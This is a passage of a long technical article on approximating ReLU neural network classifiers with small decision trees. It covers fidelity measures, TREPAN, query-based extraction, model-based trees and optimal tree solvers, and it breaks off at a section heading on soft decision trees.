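# Approximating ReLU classifiers with small decision trees: distillation, tree regularization and their limits

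## Decision trees, ReLU networks and what it means for one to match the other

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a short series of tests that a person can read from top to bottom. A neural network computes its class from thousands or billions of numerical weights, and a person can learn very little about how the network sorts its inputs from reading those weights. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to extract readable rules from trained networks. One way is to build a small tree that gives the same or nearly the same answers as the network, and to read the tree instead. Many of today's networks use a simple unit called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and the geometry of such a network has something in common with that of a tree.

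### How a tree classifies an input, and how an algorithm grows one

Each internal node of a decision tree holds a test, and each leaf holds a class. An input starts at the top node, the root, and each test sends it to the left or right child until it reaches a leaf, whose class is the tree's output. In an axis-aligned tree, every test has the form $x_i \le t$, which compares one feature with a threshold (age ≤ 40, say). Such a tree divides the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes and gives each box a class. An oblique, or multivariate, tree compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, as in $2x_1 - 3x_2 \le 1$, so its cuts can run at any angle.

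The size of a tree depends heavily on the kind of test it uses. Suppose the rule to reproduce is "positive when $x_1 > x_2$", with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single oblique test reproduces it exactly. An axis-aligned tree has to approximate the diagonal with steps. If it cuts the square into $n$ equal columns and places one threshold on $x_2$ in each, it has $2n$ leaves and misclassifies $1/(4n)$ of the inputs, so the error is 5% with ten leaves and 1% with fifty. The oblique tree is far smaller, but its reader must interpret the weighted sum, which is easy with two features and hard with sixty.

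Searching through all possible trees takes a lot of computation, so the standard algorithms are greedy. The best known are CART, which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, and C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993. Both start from a single leaf, try the available tests on its examples, keep the test that best separates the classes, and repeat this in each child. CART usually scores a test by Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares in a group of examples. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. C4.5 uses the gain ratio, which is based on entropy.

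A set of 100 examples, 30 positive and 70 negative, has impurity $1 - 0.3^2 - 0.7^2 = 0.42$. Suppose a test splits off 60 examples, all negative, and leaves 40, of which 30 are positive. The pure group has impurity 0. The mixed group has impurity 0.375 and contributes $0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.15$ because it holds 40% of the examples. The test lowers impurity from 0.42 to 0.15, a gain of 0.27, and it becomes the root if no other test has a larger gain. A second test that separates the 30 positives from the 10 negatives finishes the tree, which then has three leaves.

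A greedy algorithm chooses each test by its immediate gain, so it can miss a much better tree. Suppose two yes/no features occur in all four combinations equally often, and the class is positive when exactly one of them is "yes". Testing either feature first leaves an even mix of classes on both sides, so an algorithm that stops at zero gain returns a single leaf, although a tree with three tests would be perfect. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) call the greedy choices myopic and report that several studies gained a few percentage points of accuracy on new data by searching for a globally optimal tree. A greedy algorithm may therefore fail to find a small tree that imitates a network even when one exists.

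### ReLU units and activation patterns

A ReLU unit computes $z$, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs $\max(0, z)$. The unit is on when $z$ is positive and off otherwise. A ReLU network stacks layers of these units and ends in a final weighted sum. In a two-class classifier, a logistic function turns that sum into a probability, and the classifier predicts the positive class when the sum is above zero.

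The activation pattern of an input is the record of which units are on and which are off. Hold the pattern fixed and every $\max$ disappears from the computation, because a unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged and a unit that is off contributes zero. What remains is a chain of weighted sums, and this multiplies out to a single weighted sum of the original features plus a constant, in other words an affine function. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write it out for a network with $L$ hidden layers:

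$$\eta(x) = W^{(L)} D^{(L)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(0)} x + \tilde b$$

Here the $W$ are the network's weight matrices, $\tilde b$ collects the constants, and each $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in its layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The inputs that share an on/off pattern fill a convex region with flat sides. Not every pattern occurs. Sudjianto and colleagues construct a toy network with six hidden units that has only 22 regions, although six units allow 64 patterns.

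Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a small example. The network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three units. The first layer computes $x$, $y$ and $-y$, and the ReLU turns these into outputs $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. For the input (1, 2), the values are 1, 2 and −2 before the ReLU and 1, 2 and 0 after it. The second layer computes $-h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, which gives 1, 2 and 0. The final output is the first of these minus the second plus the third, or −1. Every other input with $x > 0$ and $y > x$ has the same activation pattern, and on all of them the output is $-x$. Over the whole plane the network computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. It has seven activation patterns but only three different formulas, $0$, $-x$ and $-y$.

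Now let this network classify an input as positive when its output exceeds zero. Since $\min(0, -x)$ never exceeds zero, the output is positive exactly when $y$ is negative. A tree with the single test $y < 0$ therefore agrees with the network everywhere, and it needs only two leaves although the network has six hidden units and seven patterns. A tree that has to match only the class can ignore any border between regions that does not separate the classes, so the number of regions is a poor guide to the size of the tree. The number of regions is also hard to compute. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting them exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm.

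Within each region, any border between the two classes is flat, so a single oblique test can express it. This makes exact conversion possible, meaning that a network can be rewritten as an oblique tree with identical output. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) gives one procedure for doing so.

### Teachers, students and surrogate trees

Most methods seek an approximate match through distillation, which trains a simpler model, the student, on the outputs of a more complex one, the teacher. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) traces the idea to 2006 work on "model compression", which trained one small model to match a large ensemble. Work in 2015 popularised it by training a small network to reproduce the ensemble's logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities. The purpose was to reduce computation. When the student is a decision tree, called a surrogate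 tree, the purpose is usually to understand the teacher.

The basic method is to run the network on a set of inputs, replace the true labels with its predictions, and grow a tree on the result with CART or a similar algorithm. Because the network can label any input, including invented ones, the supply of training examples is unlimited. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that uses the network to label extra inputs in this way.

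The recipe does not require access to the network's weights. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), uses the field's established term "pedagogical" for methods that treat the network as a black box and describe its output in terms of its input. Such methods work on any classifier that one can run. Decompositional methods instead derive rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them, while eclectic methods inspect the units but produce rules that run directly from input to output. Access to the weights can help considerably, though. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* reports that decompositional methods generally give more accurate descriptions but have trouble with large networks. Boix-Adserà includes access to the teacher itself in his definition of distillation, since distillation can then require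 far fewer resources than learning from labels alone.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A tree's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the true class. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same class as the network, whether or not that class is right. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, measure it for a tree $T$ and a model $f$ by counting agreements:

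$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{|\{x \in S : T(x) = f(x)\}|}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is the test set, which contains inputs held back from training, and the bars denote the number of members in a set. The test set represents a distribution of inputs. Boix-Adserà defines error directly on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, as the probability that student and teacher differ on an input drawn from it, and fidelity is one minus this error.

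Suppose a two-class network is right on 90 of 100 inputs, and a tree agrees with it on 90 of the 100. The tree's accuracy can be anything from 80% to 100%, depending on where the ten disagreements fall. If they all fall on the network's ten errors, the tree is right everywhere, because with only two classes it must be right when it differs from a wrong answer. The tree's accuracy drops to 80% if they all fall on inputs that the network classified correctly, since the tree then keeps the network's ten errors and adds ten of its own. Between these extremes, accuracy is 80% plus two percentage points for each disagreement that falls on a network error.

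Real trees fall somewhere in between. Craven and Shavlik tested networks and the trees extracted from them on recognising promoters in DNA (the stretches where the copying of a gene begins). The networks were 90.6% accurate and the trees 87.6%, but fidelity was only 85.7%, so the two models disagreed on 14.3% of the test examples even though their accuracies differed by three points. It follows that the tree was right and the network wrong on between 5% and 6% of the examples, and the network was right and the tree wrong on between 8% and 9%. The tree therefore correctly classified more than half of the examples the network got wrong, and each of these lowered its fidelity.

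*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* argues that accuracy is the key metric when the tree will replace the network. If the network will stay in use and the tree is meant to show what it does, fidelity is the better measure, because the tree should repeat the network's mistakes too.

High fidelity does not guarantee that the student has learned what made the teacher accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this by fitting linear surrogates, rather than trees, to ReLU networks that predict a number. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network with an $R^2$ (the share of variance accounted for) of 0.92. Against the true costs it scored 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data. This is one small dataset, and a quirk of this network probably explains some of the gap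 between the two linear models, because on the same inputs a least-squares copy of a network and a least-squares fit to the data can differ only if the network's errors follow a linear pattern. The result is still a good reason to grow a second tree on the true labels and compare it with the surrogate.

### What to compare a fidelity figure with

High fidelity is less impressive when the network gives most inputs the same label. Suppose it predicts "positive" for 10% of inputs. A single-leaf tree that always predicts "negative" has 90% fidelity, though it captures nothing about how the network distinguishes inputs. A tree with 95% fidelity removes only half of the single-leaf tree's disagreements with the network. If the network had split its inputs evenly between the two labels, 95% fidelity would mean removing nine tenths of them.

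Classes are often imbalanced in the settings where people want readable models. In the diabetes data that Bastani and colleagues used, 11.8% of patients had the disease, so a one-leaf tree that always outputs "negative" would agree 88.2% of the time with any model that flagged patients at that rate. For two-class tasks they report the $F_1$ score instead of simple agreement. $F_1$ combines the share of the tree's positives that the network also labels positive with the share of the network's positives that the tree also labels positive, and it is zero for a tree that never outputs "positive". It still needs a baseline, because if 90% of the network's outputs are positive, a tree that always outputs "positive" has an $F_1$ of about 0.95.

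The choice of test inputs can change the figure just as much. Eshbaugh trained a ReLU network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and then compared the network with a linear surrogate in three income bands. The match was about 0.65 in the middle band and in the top tenth, but 0.29 in the bottom tenth. In the top tenth, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, although it matched the network no more closely there than in the middle. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports significant gaps in fidelity between subgroups of the same dataset. An average can hide such gaps. If a tree agrees with the network on 95% of inputs from a group that makes up 90% of the data, and on half of the rest, its overall fidelity is still 90.5%.

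### Measuring the size of a tree

A tree with enough leaves can follow almost any boundary, so fidelity should be reported together with tree size. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) fixes the surrogate tree at three levels and measures its fidelity at that size. More often, researchers report the number of leaves or internal nodes, or the depth, which is the largest number of tests on any path from root to leaf.

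Average path length is the mean number of tests the tree applies to an input before the input reaches a leaf. In the tree grown above, 60% of the inputs meet one test and 40% meet two, so the average path length is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$. The tree always has three leaves and a depth of 2, but its average path length depends on the inputs and would be 1.9 if 90% of them needed both tests. This measure suits a reader who wants to follow individual predictions, because a long branch that few inputs enter barely affects it. The number of leaves is a better guide for someone who wants to understand the whole tree, since they have to read that branch too.

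All of these are proxies for comprehensibility, which Craven and Shavlik called "problematic to measure" before they settled for counting nodes and symbols. The two counts could rank trees differently. On a heart-disease dataset, the extracted trees averaged fewer internal nodes than C4.5's trees (11.8 against 17.5) but more symbols (20.8 against 17.5), because a single test in an extracted tree could combine several conditions. Thirty years later, Vidal and Ferry still find no universal consensus on what makes a model interpretable, and they treat simplicity as a practical proxy.

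Bastani and colleagues tested extracted models directly on people. They asked 46 graduate students questions about the models, such as what change to a patient's record would alter the prediction, and found their trees at least as easy to use as the rule lists and decision sets they compared them with. All the students had a background in machine learning, so the result may not carry over to a doctor or a loan officer. How easy a tree is to understand also depends on its features. Five tests on the brightness of single pixels mean very little to anyone, even though a tree of the same size by every measure can mean something to a doctor if it tests age and blood pressure.

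Saying that a small tree matches a network therefore leaves open how faithful the tree is, how large it is, which features it tests, and which inputs were used to check the match.

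## TREPAN and later methods that grow a tree by querying the network

An algorithm that grows a tree from a fixed dataset has fewer examples for choosing each test as the tree gets deeper. If 300 patients divide evenly at every test, each node has fewer than 20 after four tests. A trained network removes this limit because it can label as many new inputs as the algorithm needs. Craven and Shavlik used this idea in TREPAN in 1995. Later methods also query the network, but they change how they generate inputs, how they choose tests, or what they put in the leaves.

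### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN treats the network as an oracle, meaning a source that answers queries. A query can be a complete input or a list of constraints, such as "age above 50 and high cholesterol". Given constraints, TREPAN generates a random input that satisfies them and passes it to the network. It draws each feature's value from that feature's marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. It estimates these distributions from frequency counts for discrete features and, for continuous ones, with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each observed value and adds the bumps together.

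The algorithm begins by replacing the labels of the training examples with the network's predictions and placing all the examples at the root. It then repeatedly picks a leaf, finds a test for it, and creates two children. It picks the leaf $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the estimated share of those inputs on which the leaf and the network give the same class. Suppose one leaf has reach 0.40 and fidelity 0.95, and another has reach 0.10 and fidelity 0.60. The first scores $0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.020$ and the second $0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.040$, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first, although only a quarter as many inputs reach it.

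The sum of this score over all leaves is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network disagree, so TREPAN always tries to split the leaf that contributes most to that disagreement. The order matters because the user limits the size of the tree. C4.5 finishes one branch before it starts the next, so if it had to stop after 15 nodes, it could leave one branch detailed and another unsplit. However, the score does not measure how much a split would help, so a leaf can stay at the front of the queue even when no available test separates its classes.

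To choose a test, TREPAN gathers at least a set number of instances at the node, 1,000 in the published experiments. It uses the training examples that reached the node and, if there are too few, adds queries that satisfy every test on the path from the root. It scores single-feature tests by gain ratio, as C4.5 does, and uses the best one as the seed for a more complex kind of test.

That more complex kind is an m-of-n test, which is satisfied when at least $m$ of its $n$ conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} is satisfied when any two of "a", "not b" and "c" are true. TREPAN finds these tests by hill climbing, making one small change at a time and keeping it if the score improves. It can add "b" to the seed "a" and leave the threshold at one, which gives "a or b", or add "b" and raise the threshold to two, which gives "a and b". It can then expand 2-of-{a, b} to 2-of-{a, b, c}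 or 3-of-{a, b, c}.

An m-of-n test resembles a hidden unit, which adds up weighted inputs and responds when the sum is large enough. If the inputs are yes/no features with equal weights, the unit computes exactly an m-of-n test. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs at least 20 leaves to express a single 3-of-5 test. When a test can be satisfied in more than one way, TREPAN doesn't allow any of its features to appear in another such test on the same path. Without this rule, finding an input that satisfies the whole path could be a hard logic problem.

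TREPAN stops splitting a node when it is confident that nearly all inputs there belong to one class. It queries the network until the probability that the most common class has a share below $1 - \epsilon$ is less than $\delta$. Craven and Shavlik set both parameters to 0.05, so a node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the node's inputs get the same class. If the network gives the same answer every time, 59 queries are enough, because a class with a share of 95% would produce 59 identical answers less than 5% of the time. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a limit on internal nodes. The experiments used a limit of 15, the number of internal nodes in a complete tree of depth four.

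### What the 1995 experiments found

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. One task was to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients from 13 features. Another was to predict the party of 435 members of the US Congress from 15 features of their voting records, after removing a vote that made the task too easy. The other two were to recognise promoters among 468 DNA sequences with 57 features, and protein-coding DNA among 20,000 examples with 64 features. Craven and Shavlik used four-fold cross-validation for the protein-coding data and ten-fold for the other datasets.

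The networks had a single hidden layer of 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40 units, with the size chosen by cross-validation. A network with 0 hidden units is a linear classifier. Craven and Shavlik do not name the activation function, but TREPAN uses only the network's outputs, so it can run on a ReLU network of any depth without modification. The comparison included C4.5 and ID2-of-3, an earlier algorithm that also builds trees with m-of-n tests but learns them from the true labels.

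| Dataset | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 84.5% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 90.6% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees learned from the labels on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter dataset. The gain over C4.5 ranged from 1.1 points on protein coding, the largest dataset, to 10.8 points on heart disease, the smallest. This is consistent with invented examples helping most where real ones are scarce, though four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. On the protein data, TREPAN's main advantage was smaller trees, which averaged 10 internal nodes and 36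 symbols, compared with 155 of each for C4.5.

The fidelity figures are harder to judge, because Craven and Shavlik do not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks. An upper limit can be worked out from the accuracies. Two classifiers disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so their agreement can be at most 100% minus the difference between their accuracies. On heart disease, this limit is 86.5% for C4.5 and 90.1% for ID2-of-3. TREPAN's fidelity of 94.1% is above both limits, so its trees must have captured something specific to the networks. On the other three datasets, the limit for C4.5 is between 93.8% and 97.0%, higher than TREPAN's fidelity each time, so a tree grown without any network might have matched the networks just as well.

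The promoter result is the weakest of the four. The extracted trees agreed with the true labels more often than with the networks, so a reader would learn more from them about promoters than about the networks.

### Where the queries come from

TREPAN draws each feature independently, which can produce impossible inputs, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant. Suppose two yes/no features are each "yes" half the time and have the same value in 95% of real inputs. Drawn independently, they differ in half of the queries but only 5% of real inputs. With ten such pairs, about 60% of real inputs contain no mismatched pair, compared with only one query in a thousand.

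The network never trained on such inputs, and its answers to them are more or less arbitrary. A test that separates these answers still scores highly, so it can take up one of the 15 places in the tree. Tests further up the path do not fix this, because TREPAN still draws the second feature of a pair from its overall distribution after the tree has tested the first. The problem does not distort the published fidelity figures, since Craven and Shavlik measured them on real held-out examples, but better queries might have produced more faithful trees of the same size.

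Bastani and colleagues address this by fitting a mixture of $K$ Gaussian clusters to the inputs before they grow the tree. Each cluster $j$ has a weight $\phi_j$ and, in each feature $i$, a mean $\mu_{ji}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$. The features are independent within a cluster but not across the whole mixture, because knowing one feature gives information about which cluster an input belongs to.

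This form also makes it easy to sample at a particular node. The tests on a path confine each feature to an interval from $s_i$ to $t_i$, and within that box the weight of each cluster becomes proportional to

$$\phi_j \times p_{j1} \times p_{j2} \times \cdots \times p_{jd}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $p_{ji}$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean $\mu_{ji}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$ lands between $s_i$ and $t_i$. Multiplied together, the $p_{ji}$ give the probability that an input from the cluster falls inside the box. The algorithm picks a cluster using the new weights, then draws each feature from that cluster's normal distribution, cut off at the ends of the interval.

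For example, the data might form two equally common clusters with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 in both features and the other on 4 in both. After the test $x_1 \le 2$, the first cluster has a weight of 97.7% and the second 2.3%, so nearly all queries at this node have a second feature near 0, as real inputs would. If the algorithm drew the second feature from its marginal distribution, as TREPAN does, half of the queries would have it near 4.

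Sampling directly inside the box also saves a lot of computation. Breiman and Shang's 1996 "born again trees" method instead used rejection sampling, which draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the node. If 1% of inputs reach a node, the algorithm needs about 100,000 draws to collect 1,000 usable ones. Bastani and colleagues report that this method could not produce many new examples at the deeper levels of a tree, and their own trees had higher fidelity than born again trees at every size they tested.

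A mixture of this kind still only roughly approximates real data, and Bastani and colleagues list more expressive input distributions as future work. The right distribution also depends on what the tree is for. If the network will be used on unusual inputs, an auditor may want to query those, but the resulting fidelity then applies only to those inputs.

### What more queries guarantee

The rest of the method by Bastani and colleagues is close to CART. It uses axis-aligned tests and scores them by Gini impurity, weighting each group by its probability under the input model. Like TREPAN, the algorithm expands one leaf at a time until the tree reaches a chosen size, but it picks the leaf whose best test gives the largest gain. It therefore never picks a leaf that no single test can improve. The method used 1,000 queries per node for a diabetes model with 384 features and 200 for a controller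 with four.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of queries grows, the extracted tree approaches $T^*$, the tree that the same greedy algorithm would build if it knew every probability exactly. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, some number of queries per node is enough for the extracted tree to agree with $T^*$ on at least $1 - \epsilon$ of inputs, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. They assume that the input density is continuous and bounded, that no two tests tie for the best score, and that the trees are complete down to some depth.

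The theorem shows that differences between runs come from too few queries and shrink as the number of queries grows, but it does not specify how many are enough. It also does not guarantee that the tree matches the network, because $T^*$ itself can be a poor approximation. In the example where a class is positive if exactly one of two features is "yes", every first test has zero gain, so $T^*$ is a single leaf that agrees with the network half the time. More queries only make the algorithm more likely to return that leaf.

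In practice the method matched its teachers more closely than CART, which had no invented inputs to learn from, on all twelve problems in the comparison. Five of the teachers were neural networks, with no activation function stated:

| Dataset | Examples | Measure | Bastani and colleagues | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | $F_1$ (higher is better) | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | $F_1$ | 0.997 | 0.964 |
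| Prostate cancer | 97 | $F_1$ | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | 398 | squared error (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | 382 | squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

Most of these gains are modest, and the datasets are small. The tree for student grades copied its network poorly. The mean squared distance between them was 4.27, compared with 6.60 between the network and the true grades. A tree extracted from a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on the same data had a squared error of only 0.40. The network was evidently much harder to imitate than the forest, although on the dermatology data the forest was harder. Fidelity was reported as simple agreement for only one of the twelve problems, a controller that drives a car up a hill, where the new method reached 81.3% and CART 78.6%.

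The most detailed application was to a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. In one branch, for patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk if the record contained any of several diagnoses, including a fungal infection of the nail, and high risk if it contained none. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes. The physician suggested that patients who had them had recently seen a doctor, who might already have acted on their diabetes risk. If so, using the forest to decide who needs preventive care would withdraw it from the wrong people. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in the forest and in the data, which is an essential check because a surrogate tree can contain patterns that the original model does not.

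### Whether a second run gives the same tree

Queries are random, so two runs on the same network can produce different trees. This is a problem for someone who wants to explain the network, because a rule near the top of one tree may be missing from the next. Bastani and colleagues measured this by extracting ten trees for the diabetes task and comparing every pair node by node, counting two nodes as equal if they tested the same feature against the same threshold. With 2,000 queries per node, 52% of corresponding nodes were equal on average, compared with 22% for the born-again method. With 20,000 queries per node, the figures were 67% and 25%.

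So a third of the nodes still differed after ten times as many queries. The measure is strict, since a test of age against 50 does not match a test of age against 51, and a difference at the root misaligns every node below it. Two trees can therefore score badly and still give nearly the same output. The convergence theorem concerns outputs, so it does not contradict these results, but someone who quotes individual rules from a tree needs those rules to be stable.

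Growing a stable tree can take many queries per node. Suppose two tests compete at a node, and score each by how often its leaves would match the network. The first test is right and the second wrong on 6% of inputs, and the reverse holds on 4%, so the first is better by two percentage points. With 100 queries, the worse test comes out ahead about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 queries, this happens about 2% of the time, but in a tree with 15 such nodes there is still a chance of almost 30% that at least one gets the worse test. The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so if the first test were better by only 0.2 points, the same reliability would take about 100,000 queries per node.

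The number of queries at each node should therefore depend on how close the best candidate splits are to one another. A fixed number, such as TREPAN's 1,000, will be too many at some nodes and too few at others. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, in *Approximation Trees*, and later Zhou, Xu and Hooker proposed statistical tests that set the number so that a second run would very probably choose the same split.

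More queries cannot break an exact tie between two splits, and near-ties are common when two features carry almost the same information. The algorithm may then test systolic blood pressure in one run and diastolic in the next. A method that always returns a tree with one leaf is perfectly reproducible but useless. These tests also hold the network fixed. Retraining may change the network, and then even a perfectly stable extraction method will return a different tree.

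### Trees with a linear model in each leaf

An ordinary tree gives the same output for every input that reaches a leaf, so it needs many leaves to approximate a score that rises steadily. A model-based tree puts a small formula in each leaf, usually a weighted sum of the features. This suits ReLU networks in principle, because they are affine within each activation region. If a leaf lies inside one region, its formula can reproduce the network's score exactly. However, the borders between regions are usually at an angle to the feature axes, so axis-aligned tests cannot match them precisely.

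Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four algorithms of this type: SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. SLIM tries every feature and every threshold, fits a linear model on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest squared error. The other three use a statistical test to choose the feature, then look for a threshold, which avoids exhaustive search's tendency to favour features with many possible thresholds. They repeated each experiment 100 times on simulated data, with 1,000 training and 500 test examples. The teachers were XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, and statistical models with the correct form. None was a neural network, so the results are more about the tree algorithms than about any particular teacher.

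In one experiment, the true function was $x_1 - 8x_2$ plus two terms that changed the slope of $x_2$, one when the binary feature $x_3$ was 0 and the other when $x_1$ was above its average. The function was therefore linear in each of four regions, with $x_2$ slopes of −8, 0, 8 and 16. With XGBoost as the teacher, SLIM and GUIDE returned exactly four leaves in every run. MOB and CTree tended to split on $x_2$, which does not separate the regions, and produced trees with many more leaves and lower fidelity. All four algorithms had the same teacher and the same kind of leaf, so the difference in tree size came from how they chose splits.

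The second experiment used the function $x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$. The slope of $x_2$ changes gradually with $x_3$, so no finite set of linear pieces matches the function exactly. With XGBoost as the teacher and a strict rule for adding leaves, SLIM averaged 2.3 leaves and an $R^2$ of 0.963 on test data. A looser rule gave 14.3 leaves and an $R^2$ of 0.991. Many readers would prefer the smaller tree, since having about six times as many leaves raised $R^2$ by less than 0.03.

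The stability of the trees also varied. At an intermediate setting, SLIM's trees had between 2 and 14 leaves across the 100 runs, while MOB's had between 9 and 15. Herbinger and colleagues also compared trees by the Rand index, the share of input pairs that two trees treat alike, either by placing both inputs in one leaf or by separating them. This index ignores the order of the tests, unlike a comparison of nodes. By this measure, MOB and CTree were more stable than SLIM and GUIDE in some settings, mainly for smaller trees. The researchers recommend SLIM or GUIDE when the data contain distinct subgroups, and MOB or CTree when numerical features interact smoothly, though they add that a tree may be the wrong kind of surrogate in the smooth case.

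The number of leaves understates the complexity of these trees, because each leaf holds a constant and one weight per feature. A person can read the four numbers in a leaf when the problem has three features, but with 60 features, four leaves would contain 244 numbers.

### Fitting the best tree instead of a greedy one

All of the methods above are greedy, so low fidelity may mean that no tree of that size can imitate the network, or only that the algorithm failed to find one. An exact solver can distinguish these cases. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers for optimal decision trees "could be directly reused" for surrogates if one replaces the true labels with the teacher's outputs, but they report no experiments.

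Their survey describes two families of solver. The first writes the whole tree as a mathematical programme. One version, for yes/no features and a fixed depth, has variables that record which feature each node tests and which class each leaf gives. Each example is a unit of flow that can pass from the root through a leaf only if that leaf gives its correct class. The solver looks for the tree that lets the most flow through. With the network's predictions as the labels, this maximum divided by the number of examples is the highest fidelity that any tree of that depth can reach on the sample. If it is 80%, a better search cannot improve on it, and higher fidelity requires a larger tree or other tests.

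The second family uses dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer, together with bounds that rule out unpromising trees early. Its running time depends mainly on the number of features and the number of values each can take. This is a problem for surrogates that learn from queries, because 1,000 random values of a continuous feature give up to 999 thresholds to consider, and more queries add more. Some recent methods save time by optimising only the upper levels of the tree and building the lower levels greedily. A solver's guarantee also covers only the sample it received, but new queries take little compute, so the tree's fidelity is easy to check on fresh inputs.

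When the teacher is a random forest rather than a network, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compute the smallest single tree that gives the same output on every input. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. Their method can be restricted to match the forest exactly only in regions that contain data, which shrinks the problem and avoids describing the forest's behaviour on inputs that never occur.

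Optimal search does not remove the instability described above, because many different trees may be almost equally good. Statisticians call the set of near-optimal trees the Rashomon set, and Vidal and Ferry describe algorithms that list all or most of it for a given dataset. If the labels are a network's predictions, a reader could use such a list to see which tests appear in nearly every good surrogate and which appear in only a few. The reader would learn more from this than from a single tree whose details depend on the random draw.

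### Fidelity as the confidence of a single rule

People often use a surrogate tree to explain a single decision, in which case only one path through it matters. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool for querying a decision tree, which may be the deployed model or a surrogate for it. A user can ask why a person received a certain class, or what would have to be different to change the class. They can also add conditions, such as that age may not decrease. The tool expresses the tree's paths and the user's conditions as linear inequalities, then finds the inputs that satisfy all of them.

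When the tree is a surrogate, the tool estimates each leaf's fidelity, which is the probability that the original model gives the leaf's class to an input that reaches it. The tool reports this as the rule's confidence, and a user can choose to see only rules above a minimum confidence. In one demonstration on census records, a surrogate of depth 3 agreed with an XGBoost model on 92.1% of held-out people when predicting who earns more than $50,000. A user can check the fidelity of a single leaf to see whether the rule for a particular person falls well below that average.

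Even a leaf's fidelity can be too coarse a measure. When a user asks what would have to change, the answer usually covers only part of a leaf, because the user's conditions exclude the rest. If the leaf's fidelity is 95%, that part may lie entirely within the 5% where the surrogate is wrong. REASONX therefore estimates fidelity separately for that part. It draws 10,000 points uniformly from the region, runs the original model on them, and reports the share that receive the predicted class. It can do this only if the answer fixes every categorical feature and bounds every continuous one.

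Like TREPAN's queries, uniform sampling ignores the relations between features, and State and colleagues warn that the estimated fidelity may differ from the fidelity on real data. They considered fitting a model of the data instead, as Bastani and colleagues did, but this would require an additional dataset, and a narrow region may contain too few real people to fit a reliable model.

State and colleagues also split the census records in half and trained a tree of depth 3 on each half, this time as the model itself rather than as a surrogate. The two trees had nearly identical rules for the person in question, but the capital gain needed to change the prediction to the higher income class was above $5,095.50 in the first tree and above $5,119 in the second. Someone who relied on the first tree and stopped at a gain between the two figures would still be assigned to the lower income class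 by the second.

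## Soft decision trees trained on a network's predictions

With a hard threshold, one extra dollar of capital gain can move a person from one income class to the other. Hard thresholds also rule out gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting every weight in the direction that lowers the error. A slight shift in a threshold usually leaves every training example on the same path, so the error doesn't change and the gradient is zero. CART and TREPAN avoid this problem by searching for one test at a time. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced the hard tests with gradual ones, which let them choose the tree's size in advance and train all its nodes together on a network's predictions.

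### How an input spreads through the tree

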